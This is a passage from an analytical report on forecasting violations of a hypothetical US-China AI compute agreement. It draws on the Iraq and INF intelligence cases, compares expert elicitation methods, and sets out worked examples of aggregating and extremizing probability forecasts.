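The clearest example of analysts misreading evidence is their response to Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, although they had the same dimensions and material as the tubes in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. According to the Commission, they had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved".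 An Iraqi government would have said the same thing whether it was building rockets or centrifuges, so the statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed the analysts' estimate. The match with the declared rockets should have lowered their estimate that the tubes were for centrifuges.

In February 2003, Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, cited an intercepted order as proof that Iraq was obstructing inspectors. In it, one Iraqi commander told another to remove references to "nerve agents". The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts* describes a later military study that rejected Powell's reading and used the episode to show how Iraq's attempts to cooperate could backfire. When a state clears out the remains of an old weapons programme, it may look much like it is hiding a current one.

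According to the Arms Control Association, UN inspectors reported before the invasion of Iraq that they had found no evidence of stockpiles or a revived nuclear programme. How far this should have lowered the estimated probability that Iraq had weapons depends on how likely inspectors were to find them. If the starting estimate was 80% and inspectors had a 50% chance of finding existing weapons, the estimate should have fallen to 67%. If they had an 80% chance, it should have fallen to 44%. These inputs are invented, but they suggest that good reasoning would not have ruled out weapons in Iraq. The Commission likewise says that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about how little they knew.

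The agencies also counted some evidence more than once. Nearly all their information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The president's daily intelligence briefings made this error more likely, because a series of reports on one subject seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from the same person. Three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, should raise a 20% forecast to 87%. Three reports from one source should raise it to only 43%, or not at all if the source made them up.

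Much of the evidence was also old. A review published by the CIA found that the pre-war analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on untested assumptions. Another CIA review, written in 2006, faulted analysts for failing to consider how events looked from Baghdad (National Security Archive, 2012). As Time summarized the agency's explanation, the CIA assumed Saddam was still lying about his weapons because he had lied about them before.

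The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgments. If it was right, analysts could easily make the same errors under a compute agreement. They had counted Iraq's failure to account for old stockpiles against it, and they could do the same to China over smuggled chips that its government cannot trace.

### How the case against Russia's missile grew

The United States took much longer to find that Russia's 9M729 missile violated the INF Treaty, and the finding appears to have been correct. The dates come mainly from the Congressional Research Service.

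| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins developing the missile in secret |
| 2008 | American officials notice activity that raises concerns |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins telling members of Congress |
| 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds a violation |
| November 2017 | An American official names the missile |
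| November 2018 | The United States describes the tests in detail |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States gives notice of withdrawal |
| 2 August 2019 | The withdrawal takes effect |

About six years passed between the first suspicion and a public finding, and nearly five more before the notice of withdrawal. During that time Russia finished testing the missile and began deploying it.

The case against Russia was strong because two pieces of evidence meant much more together than separately. Russia's long flights from a fixed launcher and its short flights from a mobile one could each have been legal. If each had a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying them would raise a 20% forecast of a violation to 50%. But a compliant country had little reason to test the same missile in both ways. If the combination had a ratio of 20, the forecast would rise to 83%. Multiplying separate ratios can therefore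 understate the evidence, although it overstated the evidence from Curveball.

Russia's replies were less informative. It denied any violation, but an innocent country would have done the same. It acknowledged the missile's existence only after the United States had named it, which is somewhat more suspicious, since Russia had less reason to conceal a legal missile. In January 2019 it showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés, but they couldn't determine the missile's range from that.

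More evidence emerged after the treaty ended. Ukrainian prosecutors said that a 9M729 fired in October 2025 flew more than 1,200 km, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). Outside experts who examined photographs of debris thought it probably came from a 9M729. Ukraine is at war with Russia, Reuters could not verify where the photographs were taken, and Russia might have extended the missile's range after 2019. Even so, a flight that long is much more likely if the American finding was right.

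The American agencies had also observed particular flights, which would have looked different if Russia had complied, and they gave Russia the coordinates of the tests. The case against Iraq had depended far more on assumptions about what Saddam Hussein wanted. The public could not see this difference in 2014 because the State Department's report cited no evidence, so an outside forecaster had to decide how far to trust a government that had been badly wrong about Iraq twelve years earlier.

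### When a state knows what inspectors look for

In November 2018, Coats said in a statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, that Russia seemed to have designed its tests to disguise the banned missile and probably expected the legal missiles it was developing at the same site to provide cover. A party to a compute agreement could similarly hide a forbidden training run among permitted ones that use the same chips and produce similar network traffic.

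Past detection rates tend to overstate the chance of catching future violators, because governments learn how others were caught. Suppose authorities found 50% of past violators, but the next violator has studied their methods and has only a 20% chance of being caught. After ten years without a detection, the probability of a violation should be 17%, but a forecaster who relied on the old rate would say 12%.

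Strong inspections can lower the forecast chance of cheating both by deterring violations and by finding none. A forecaster who counts both effects in full will be overconfident, because a state that cheats despite strong inspections has probably found a way around them. Suppose inspections that catch 80% of ordinary violations have deterred most states, leaving a 5% chance of cheating. If the remaining cheaters were as easy to catch as ordinary violators, ten years without a finding would lower that chance to about 1%. If they face only a 30% chance of a finding, it falls to about 4%.

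An accuser can make later cheating harder to detect by explaining its evidence. According to Coats, Russia responded to American complaints partly by demanding information that would help it learn how the United States had detected the missile. In a compute agreement, inspectors could partly offset this problem by requiring parties to keep their records for years, because a cheater would then have to fool future analysts as well as present ones.

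### Findings that governments delay or withhold

Officials and outsiders can reasonably give different forecasts after the same decade without public accusations. Suppose intelligence agencies discover 80% of violations and wrongly suspect 5% of compliant parties. An official who knows that the agencies have found nothing should lower a 20% forecast of a violation to 5%. If the government announces only 62.5% of the violations it discovers, an outsider who has heard no accusation should forecast 12%, as in the reference case.

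The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, could leave a large gap between what the United States and China know and what everyone else knows. Each of the two governments would run its own verification effort, and the treaty's technical body could not filter or withhold information from either. The body's staff would face criminal penalties for leaks, so everyone else would depend on what the two governments chose to announce.

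In the INF case, the United States released its evidence in stages. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* dates the first public use of the missile's name to 29 November 2017, more than three years after the finding. The Diplomat's *US Intelligence Chief Clarifies the Nature of Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) notes that the most detailed description came a year later, at the end of a week that began with a long Russian press conference on the dispute. By then Trump had said the United States would leave the treaty. The delay may have protected intelligence sources, but the evidence also came out when it helped justify that decision.

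A forecaster should therefore adjust *d* and *f* for what the accusing government wants. A government trying to save an agreement may keep quiet about a violation, and one looking for a way out may announce a doubtful one. With invented values and the usual starting point of 20%, the difference looks like this:

| The accusing government wants to | *d* | *f* | Probability of a violation after silence | Probability after an accusation |
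|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 20% | 1% | 17% | 83% |
| Leave the agreement | 70% | 20% | 9% | 47% |

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, while insisting that the treaty still served American interests. On these numbers, its accusation deserved much more weight than the same accusation from a government already preparing to withdraw, even though the administration published no evidence.

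## Asking experts for probabilities

Past treaties give a starting rate for violations, but historical records don't show how likely China would be to hide chips under an agreement that nobody has signed, or how likely American agencies would be to notice. A forecaster has to get those estimates from people, as numbers, because verbal answers are too vague. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put its chance of success at 30% and described this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance". He reportedly took that to mean the odds were good. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) recounts the episode and cites a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%.

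When experts give estimates as a group, junior people defer to senior ones, and people shift their estimates towards the first figure anyone mentions. Most people also give ranges that are too narrow. Researchers have designed several methods to limit these errors.

### Four structured methods

In a Delphi exercise, participants answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. The organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, participants revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to contradict a superior openly or lose face by changing their mind. But people may move towards the middle of the group only because it is the middle, and readers can then mistake the resulting agreement for knowledge.

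The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of individual estimates. Participants research the question and answer it alone, then see each other's answers and reasons and discuss them with a facilitator. Each then gives a second estimate in private, and the organiser averages these second estimates. The discussion brings out misunderstandings of the question, and the private second round protects people who remain unconvinced from pressure to agree.

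SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, aims for a single agreed answer and suits quantities, such as the number of H100e that China could hide. Each expert first gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a median, then quartiles. Starting with the extremes stops people from fixing on a best guess and adding a little on each side. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers, and the group discusses the differences. The group then agrees on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion, which lets people who still disagree settle on one curve. A forceful participant can have too much influence at this stage.

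Roger Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer test questions to which only the organiser knows the answers. Experts answer these alongside the real questions, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have about one true value below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and 50th, nine between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th. An expert whose counts were four, six, six and four would get a calibration score of 0.006 and almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about 0.6% of the time. The weight also depends on how narrow the ranges are, so experts cannot gain weight by giving very wide ones.

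Cooke's method guards against trusting experts for their reputation, but good test questions about a compute agreement would be hard to write. An organiser could ask how many inspections took place under New START in a given year, or how much electricity a particular data centre used. Doing well on these would show that an expert can estimate quantities, which is weak evidence that they can judge what Chinese leaders would do.

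*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, a 2025 report on an IDEA workshop, says that experts generally give more accurate estimates when they discuss and revise them than when they answer a simple survey. It also says that IDEA is too new to have a long-run record, and that only two studies have tested Delphi over decades. Because there is so little evidence that one such method is more accurate than another, the choice can depend on the question. IDEA seems best for estimating the chance of a violation, where a forecaster needs to see how much the experts disagree, and SHELF or Cooke's method seems best for quantities such as the number of hidden chips.

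### The 2025 workshop on government control of AI

That workshop is probably the closest precedent in AI policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted to know whether the US government would lead the project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. The question assumed that someone in the United States would build such a system by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped, and also acquired the finished model.

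The organisers listed 82 candidates, scored them on knowledge of government, knowledge of AI and forecasting record, and invited 26. Eleven took part, which was within the target the organisers had set because groups larger than about 6 to 12 gain little accuracy. Six were professional forecasters, and the other five were policy experts with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and AI companies.

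The three-hour online session began with training for people new to forecasting. After going over the definitions, participants entered private estimates with their reasons, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. The organisers showed them 35 past American innovations in five overlapping groups. The government had led 23% of the historical AI developments, 40% of the general-purpose technologies, 57% of the dual-use technologies, 63% of the ambitious scientific projects and 78% of the megaprojects. A statistical tool that weighted the groups equally gave a 59% probability that the government would lead the new system, with a 90% interval of 21–88%. A facilitator from RAND then led a discussion, after which participants gave their final estimates.

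The result was 34%, the average of the eleven participants' central estimates. Forecasters averaged 28% and policy experts 40%. Participants' 90% intervals averaged 11–61%. An interval around the probability of a single event has no obvious meaning, so the organisers defined it as the range likely to contain the answer of a perfectly rational forecaster with all available information. Some specialists in the method would ask for such intervals only to make people consider how they could be wrong, and would then discard the intervals.

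Eight of the eleven said the historical data had led them to raise their estimates. The organisers nevertheless concluded that the workshop changed few minds, because initial estimates predicted final ones with an R² of 0.9. But R² doesn't measure how far people moved, and it would have been 1 if all eleven had added ten points. The organisers also report that the changes were fairly small on average, which supports their conclusion better. The average interval hardly changed either, widening from 48.9 points to 50.1.

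Workshop participants also estimated how likely the military or intelligence agencies would be to control a government-led project, if there was one. Several missed the "if", so their early answers were invalid. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) likewise found signs that participants in a forecasting pilot had interpreted its concepts differently, despite efforts to define them. Participants could easily overlook the condition in a question about treaty compliance too, because it assumes an agreement that most of them will think unlikely.

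### Adapting the workshop to the reference case

For the reference case, the procedure could go as follows:

1. The organisers circulate the agreement's text and an exact question, such as whether China would deliberately keep more than 60,000 H100e outside monitored sites at any time in the ten years while still bound.
2. Participants restate the question in their own words, which should expose anyone who is forecasting whether the governments would sign.
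3. Each privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate for the chance of a violation, the chance of a public finding if there is one, and the chance of a false finding if there is not.
4. They see each other's answers and reasons, and revise.
5. They see the violation rates from past treaties, and revise again.
6. They discuss the largest disagreements and give final estimates in private.

The 2025 workshop recorded how estimates changed over steps 4 and 5 combined, so its organisers could tell only from written comments whether participants had changed their estimates because of the data or because of each other. In step 5, participants should see the full set of ten-year rates, from 0.9% for NPT members without nuclear weapons to 22% for the great powers with disputed cases included, because showing only one rate would push everyone towards it.

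Asking for the three probabilities separately also makes it possible to check whether a participant's answers are consistent. Someone who answers 20%, 50% and 5%, the values in the reference case, should expect a public finding 14% of the time. If the same person gives 25% when asked directly about a finding, at least one answer needs revising. The workshop allowed a similar check, because participants split their overall forecast among five kinds of government project. The parts added up to the overall forecast exactly for seven participants, were off by one point for three, and were off by eight points for one.

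### A larger study of nuclear risk

In 2024, Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network surveyed 110 nuclear policy experts and 41 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, instead of holding a workshop. Their main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. Participants spent a median of nine hours on two surveys, the first about how a catastrophe might happen and the second about policies to prevent one.

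The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%, while a separate sample of 401 members of the public gave 10%. Experts disagreed widely with each other. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%, compared with 0.15% to 2.3% for superforecasters. General views don't obviously explain the gap between the two groups, because they were about equally likely to call nuclear deterrence fragile or robust. The gap also varied a lot from question to question.

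| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan before 2030 | 25% | 19% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons by 2030 | 25% | 30% |
| Nuclear catastrophe by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Another state acquires nuclear weapons by 2030 | 1% | 5% |
| A non-state group acquires them by 2030 | 1% | 0.3% |
| Deliberate detonation, other than a test, by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Accidental detonation by 2030 | 1% | 0.05% |

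In the second survey, participants estimated how much each policy would change the risk. They were to count only the policy's own effects and ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between the countries. The same distinction separates the 20% forecast for an agreement that governments choose from the 42% forecast for one that outsiders impose. A survey on compute limits should ask for both kinds of forecast.

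Experts expected larger reductions in risk from policies than superforecasters did. The median expert thought a secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, while the median superforecaster said 15%. For six policies together, the medians were 50% for experts and 42% for superforecasters. Among the 25 experts asked about a successor to New START, the median estimates were a 20% reduction in risk and a 20% chance that the successor would happen. More experienced experts tended to expect smaller reductions from policies. Arms control specialists may therefore give more hopeful estimates than forecasters of how much inspections would reduce cheating, though the study can't show who is right.

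A third of the participants gave at least one answer that contradicted their other answers or their written reasons, and the study dropped those answers. The usual mistake was to make an overall forecast higher or lower than both of its conditional parts. If *E* is some event, such as a collapse in US-China relations, and *V* is a violation, then

P(*V*) = P(*E*)·P(*V* if *E*) + (1 − P(*E*))·P(*V* if not *E*)

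so the overall probability has to lie between the two conditional ones. Someone who gives 20% overall cannot give 12% if relations hold and 15% if they collapse. Software could point this out while the participant was still there to correct it.

Few exercises like these seem to have covered AI agreements. The closest is perhaps the one in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), in which experienced Metaculus forecasters estimated how likely various confidence-building measures were to succeed. Those measures are voluntary, so the estimates are weak evidence of how often states would break a binding limit. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes another pilot, which compared skilled forecasters with subject experts, and uses the size of their disagreement as one sign of how uncertain the forecasts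 are.

### Probabilities below 1%

Some of the probabilities behind a compliance forecast are far smaller than the reference case's 20%. In the earlier example of chips scattered over 20,000 secret sites, the result depended on whether the chance of exposure at each site was one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Hardly anyone can distinguish between those two probabilities by intuition.

The nuclear study suggests that experts don't try to make such distinctions. Their median was exactly 1% for four very different events in the table, while the superforecasters' medians for the same events ranged from 0.05% to 5%. Many experts may have been using 1% to mean "very unlikely". The middle half of their forecasts for an accidental detonation spanned a factor of 1,000, from 0.01% to 10%.

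Rounding matters more when a forecaster uses the number in a later calculation. Suppose an expert thinks a state has a 0.4% chance of starting to cheat in any year, which comes to 3.9% over ten years. Rounding the annual chance up to 1% raises the ten-year chance to 9.6%, and rounding it down to zero makes the ten-year chance zero too. Asking about the whole decade avoids some of this error, because the answer is large enough to state in whole percentages.

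The format of a question can matter even more. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When the institute gave them examples of unlikely events and asked for odds, the median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. Since the examples and the format changed together, either could have caused the drop. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller among experts and superforecasters, and said researchers had studied low-probability forecasting very little.

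Stating probabilities as frequencies is a common way to make them easier to understand. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that, for probabilities below 1%, frequencies may work better than percentages if the denominator stays the same. Readers can easily think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number, but they won't make that mistake with 14 in 10,000 and 20 in 10,000. However, a format that helps readers may not help the experts who supply the numbers. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical experts found it very hard to picture a hundred patients with particular features of a rare cancer. Experts would find it even harder to picture a hundred US-China compute agreements.

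Comparisons with known risks may be easier. An organiser could ask whether a false accusation against China in a given year is more or less likely than an event with a familiar frequency, then repeat the question with rarer or more common events until the expert can't choose. In light of the extinction survey, the examples shouldn't all be extremely rare, and some should be clearly more likely than the event in question.

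Very small answers also deserve suspicion for a reason that no format can fix. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an engineer calculates a one-in-10,000 chance that a state could defeat the seals on a monitored data centre. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of defeat if it is, the overall chance is

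0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.5%

or about 50 times the engineer's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a more precise calculation within the same argument would barely change the forecast.

### Splitting the question into steps

Breaking a question into parts can improve accuracy, and it lets specialists answer the parts they understand. For a deliberate violation, the parts might be that the government decides to cheat (25%), that it manages to hide more than 60,000 H100e (90%), and that it is still bound by the agreement when it does so (90%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 20%.

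Participants should give the second and third probabilities on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. A participant who forgets this might estimate that a typical government has a 40% chance of being able to hide that many chips and a 70% chance of staying in the agreement, and would arrive at 7%. Small errors in the same direction also compound. If there were five steps and a cautious expert set each probability at nine-tenths of its correct value, the product would be 41% too low.

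Multiplying the median answers for separate steps can also give a different result from multiplying each expert's own answers and then taking the median. In the nuclear study, the median risk was 5% and the median reduction from a crisis network was 25%, which gives a fall of 1.25 percentage points. The median of the falls implied by each expert's own answers was 0.85 points. An organiser should therefore multiply each person's answers first and then combine the results across people, for which there are several possible formulas.

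Splitting the question by route instead of by step creates the opposite danger of leaving something out. Experts might list a new secret site, an old one that predates the agreement, smuggled chips that officials ignore, and chips removed from declared data centres. If each had a 4% chance and the routes never overlapped, the total would be 16%. A forgotten fifth route with the same chance, perhaps a front company's data centre in a third country, would make the true figure 20%. Adding a line for "any other route" helps, though people tend to give it too low a probability. A very long list can push the total too high, since people are inclined to give every named route a percentage point or two. Participants should estimate the total directly as well as route by route, then explain any large difference.

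### Who should be on the panel

No profession covers everything that a compliance forecast needs.

| Group | Best placed to judge | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty specialists | How governments behave towards inspectors, and when they withdraw | May know little about chips and may favour agreements |
| Chip and data-centre engineers | How much compute a state could hide, and how quickly | No special insight into leaders' motives |
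| Intelligence officers | The chance of detecting a hidden site | Cannot share their evidence |
| Generalist forecasters | Turning mixed evidence into a number | May overlook technical or legal details |

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found forecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall on 38 near-term questions, so past results give little reason to choose only one group. A mixed panel of about a dozen could include two or three people from each row. The engineers could just estimate how many chips a state could hide, and the others could use that estimate to forecast whether China would cheat.

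Intelligence officers are the most awkward experts to include. If one officer puts the chance of detecting a hidden site at 80% and everyone else says 50%, the others can't tell whether the officer knows of a secret source or is overconfident, and the officer can't explain in an IDEA discussion. Officers who agree with each other may all have read the same report, as with Curveball's invented laboratories. A separate panel of people with security clearances could discuss the evidence properly and release only its estimate. But a potential violator could still infer something from that estimate about how closely others were watching, and a government that wanted to deter cheating would have a motive to publish a high estimate.

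Nationality may matter as much as profession. The nuclear study had very few participants from East Asia or Eastern Europe, partly because it was only in English, and most of its experts came from universities and think tanks. A panel on the reference case would have to guess how China would behave if none of its members knew the Chinese government from the inside. American and Chinese participants might each think the other country more likely to cheat, so the organisers should ask everyone about both countries and publish the answers by nationality.

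People who agree to spend hours on a forecast about AI treaties are more likely than their colleagues to care about such treaties, and perhaps to want one. Williams and colleagues tried to widen their sample by asking people to nominate two others who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. In a similar survey about a compute agreement, the nominees who disagree should include people who think no such agreement could work.

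## Combining many forecasts into one

A panel produces several probabilities, but a government usually wants one. The rule for combining them hardly matters for common events. If five experts answer 40%, 45%, 55%, 60% and 70%, the four rules below all give between 54% and 56%. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of experts when the event is rare.

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that one party violates the reference case's limit within ten years at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. (For this example, their estimates replace the usual 20%.) The mean is (1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 30)/5 = 9.6%. The median, the middle estimate, is 5%.

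An organiser can also average the answers as log-odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Answer | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.595 |
| 2% | 0.0204 | −3.892 |
| 5% | 0.0526 | −2.944 |
| 10% | 0.1111 | −2.197 |
| 30% | 0.4286 | −0.847 |
| Average | | −2.895 |

Converting the average log-odds back gives odds of *e*^−2.895 = 0.0553 and a probability of 0.0553/1.0553, or 5.2%. Some forecasters then push the result further from 50%, which they call extremizing. With a factor of 1.5, the log-odds become 1.5 × −2.895 = −4.343, the odds 0.0130 and the probability 1.3%.

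The highest result is more than seven times the lowest. Leaving out any one expert would change the mean by a factor of only about two, to between 4.5% and 11.8%. If a violation would cost a government $100 billion, a $5 billion inspection programme that was sure to prevent it would seem a bargain at a 9.6% chance of a violation. It would roughly break even at 5.2% and seem a waste of money at 1.3%.

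### The reasoning behind each average

The case for the mean is clearest if one of the five experts is right and nobody knows which. Each then has a 20% chance of being right, so the overall chance of a violation is the mean of their answers. The mean also preserves a minority warning. The expert who said 30% contributes 6 of the mean's 9.6 percentage points, so the mean would still be 6% if the other four were certain the party would comply. A careless answer of 30% would raise the mean just as much.

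The 2024 survey of nuclear experts reported medians, and its headline figure was 5%. Using the median limits the effect of careless answers, but the figure would still be 5% if the most worried expert had said 90%, so it shows little about the views of the most worried participants.

Averaging in log-odds gives more weight to differences between small probabilities. On this scale, 1% and 0.1% are as far apart as 50% and 91%. That makes sense if the expert who says 0.1% has strong evidence, but it also means that one near-zero answer can drag down the result:

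| | Mean | Median | Log-odds average | Pushed outward by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five answers | 9.6% | 5% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| The lowest answer is one in a million | 9.4% | 5% | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| The highest answer is 90% | 21.6% | 5% | 9.2% | 3.1% |

If one expert answered exactly zero, averaging the log-odds would give a combined forecast of zero, whatever the others answered. Martin (2026) replaced zeros with 0.1% in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, a statistical study of tournament forecasts. If the most confident of the five experts answered zero, replacing that answer with 0.1% would give a combined forecast of 3.4%, but replacing it with 0.0001% would give 0.9%. The organiser's choice of replacement would therefore affect the result more than most of the experts' answers.

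Log-odds averages can also fail to add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three events, exactly one of which must happen. Three experts each give a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The log-odds average is 32.5% for each event, or about 97% in total, while the average probability is a third for each. The shortfall grows as the experts become more confident. Suppose an agreement can end in compliance, violation or withdrawal, and each of three experts gives a different outcome 98% and the other two 1% each. The log-odds averages then add up to only 44%. The organiser can rescale them to 100%, but the result for violation would then depend on how the question divided up the other outcomes.

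Unlike the mean, the log-odds average gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. In the reference case, a public finding of a violation multiplies the odds by 10. Updating the five answers and then averaging their log-odds gives 36%, and so does updating the log-odds average of 5.2%. Updating the five answers and then taking their mean gives 39%, but updating the mean of 9.6% gives 52%. These two results differ because the finding is also evidence about the experts. The one who said 30% had expected a finding more than the others had, and now deserves more weight. Adding the right amount of weight raises the 39% to 52%.

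### When to push the result outward

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why an average forecast is often too cautious in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*. One reason is that random errors near the ends of the probability scale are lopsided. If the best estimate is 1%, an expert can go too low by at most one point but too high by many, so errors raise the mean but affect the median much less.

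Their other reason applies to every average. A sensible forecaster who knows that some evidence is missing gives a less extreme probability. If one expert has studied China's electricity use, another its chip purchases and a third its military budget, and each finds nothing suspicious, each might say 5%. Someone who had seen all three sets of evidence could reasonably go lower. Baron and colleagues correct for this with the formula

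*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

which multiplies the log-odds by *a*.

A coin example in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) shows when it is right to push a combined forecast further from 50%. A coin has an unknown bias, and every bias is equally likely. Two people each see one flip, both see heads, and both correctly put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. If they saw different flips, the combined evidence is two heads and the right answer is 3/4. If they saw the same flip, the right answer is still 2/3, and pushing the forecast further from 50% would be a mistake.

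Experts on treaty compliance may often rely on the same evidence. If five analysts had relied on Curveball's invented account of mobile laboratories in Iraq, moving their average closer to certainty would have made a bad forecast worse. *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* shows why adding more analysts wouldn't have helped. If every forecast gives half its weight to a shared report pointing to 30% and half to private evidence that averages 10%, the mean will approach 20% however many forecasters are added. To correct for the shared evidence, the paper proposes also asking each expert to predict the average of the others' answers.

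When experts share information, it can even be right to make their average forecast less extreme, according to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017). *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) finds that the average from a team of superforecasters often needs little or no adjustment toward 0% or 100%. The same is probably true of an IDEA panel, whose members discuss their evidence before giving final estimates.

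### Which way is outward?

Baron and colleagues' formula pushes a forecast away from 50%. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* describes extremizing more precisely as moving a forecast away from the prior probability, the estimate people would make before seeing any particular evidence. For treaty violations, the prior is a historical base rate well below 50%.

The five experts' forecasts have a log-odds average of 5.2%. The example below multiplies the distance, in log-odds, between that average and different starting points by 1.5. One starting point is 50%, and the others are ten-year rates from past treaties.

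| Starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3% |
| 22% (great powers, including disputed cases) | 2.4% |
| 10% (US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties) | 3.8% |
| 0.9% (NPT members without nuclear weapons) | 12% |

With the lowest base rate, 0.9%, extremizing raises the experts' forecast of 5.2%, because experts who go that far above the base rate have presumably seen something worrying. An organiser who doesn't know which base rate the experts started from can't tell whether extremizing should raise or lower the forecast.

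Neyman and Roughgarden also calculate how far to push the mean away from the prior. They look for the factor with the best guaranteed performance across many ways in which experts' evidence might overlap, provided that each extra expert adds less than the one before. The factor is about 1.53 for five experts and approaches √3, or about 1.73, for large panels. They score each rule by its improvement over the prior, as a share of the improvement that someone who knew all the evidence would achieve. For five experts, the guaranteed share is 20% for picking one at random, 34% for the mean and 41% for the mean pushed away from a known prior. If the prior is unknown, no rule does much better than the mean.

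Their result concerns averages of ordinary quantities, such as economic growth. Applying it directly to probabilities can produce impossible values. For example, multiplying the distance between 9.6% and 50% by 1.53 moves the forecast to −12%. Using log-odds avoids this, but the guarantee may no longer hold.

### Tests on real forecasts

Tests on tournament data mostly favour pushing the combined forecast away from 50%. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) tested a rule that averages the forecasts' log-odds and multiplies the result by a factor greater than 1. On forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, the rule beat several common alternatives. But the data only narrowed the factor to between about 1.2 and 3.9. Across that range, the five experts' combined forecast runs from 3.4% down to about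 1 in 85,000.

Baron and colleagues tested their formula on 80 questions from the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team. The best extremizing factor for the mean forecast was 2.43 among people who rated themselves as more expert on a question and 3.08 among the rest. These factors improved the Brier score from 0.187 to 0.148 for the first group and from 0.196 to 0.139 for the second. They chose the factors after seeing the outcomes, which makes the results look better than they would on new questions. They also left out a question they considered misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing reduces accuracy most on such questions. One omission among 80 probably doesn't overturn the finding, but a forecast of treaty violations is mainly useful if it works when a violation surprises most people.

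In a larger comparison, Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* applied several rules to 899 resolved Metaculus questions. The scores below give more weight to recent forecasts.

| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always forecast the base rate of 36% | 0.230 |
| Mean | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.121 |
| Log-odds average | 0.116 |
| Log-odds average, pushed away from 50% by 1.55 | 0.111 |
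| Log-odds average, pushed away from 36% by Neyman and Roughgarden's factor | 0.106 |

The best rule used a base rate that nobody could have known exactly in advance, as Sevilla acknowledges. Giving recent forecasts extra weight mattered more than the choice between the mean and the log-odds average. Without that weight, the mean scored 0.138 and the log-odds average scored 0.130.

These results are weak evidence about rare events. In Sevilla's data, 36% of the events happened. In the Good Judgment data that Martin used, the less common outcome made up about 20% of the observations. Even if all 69 of Satopää and colleagues' questions had concerned events with a 2% chance, only one or two would have happened, too few to choose a factor from.

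The Brier score also barely penalizes forecasts of rare events for being too low. If the true chance is 5.2% and extremizing lowers the forecast to 1.3%, the average score worsens by only 0.0015. If the true chance is 78% and extremizing raises the forecast from 70% to 78%, the score improves by more than four times as much. A rule could therefore get the best score in a tournament because it improves mid-range forecasts, even if it makes forecasts of rare events far too low.

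### Giving better forecasters more weight

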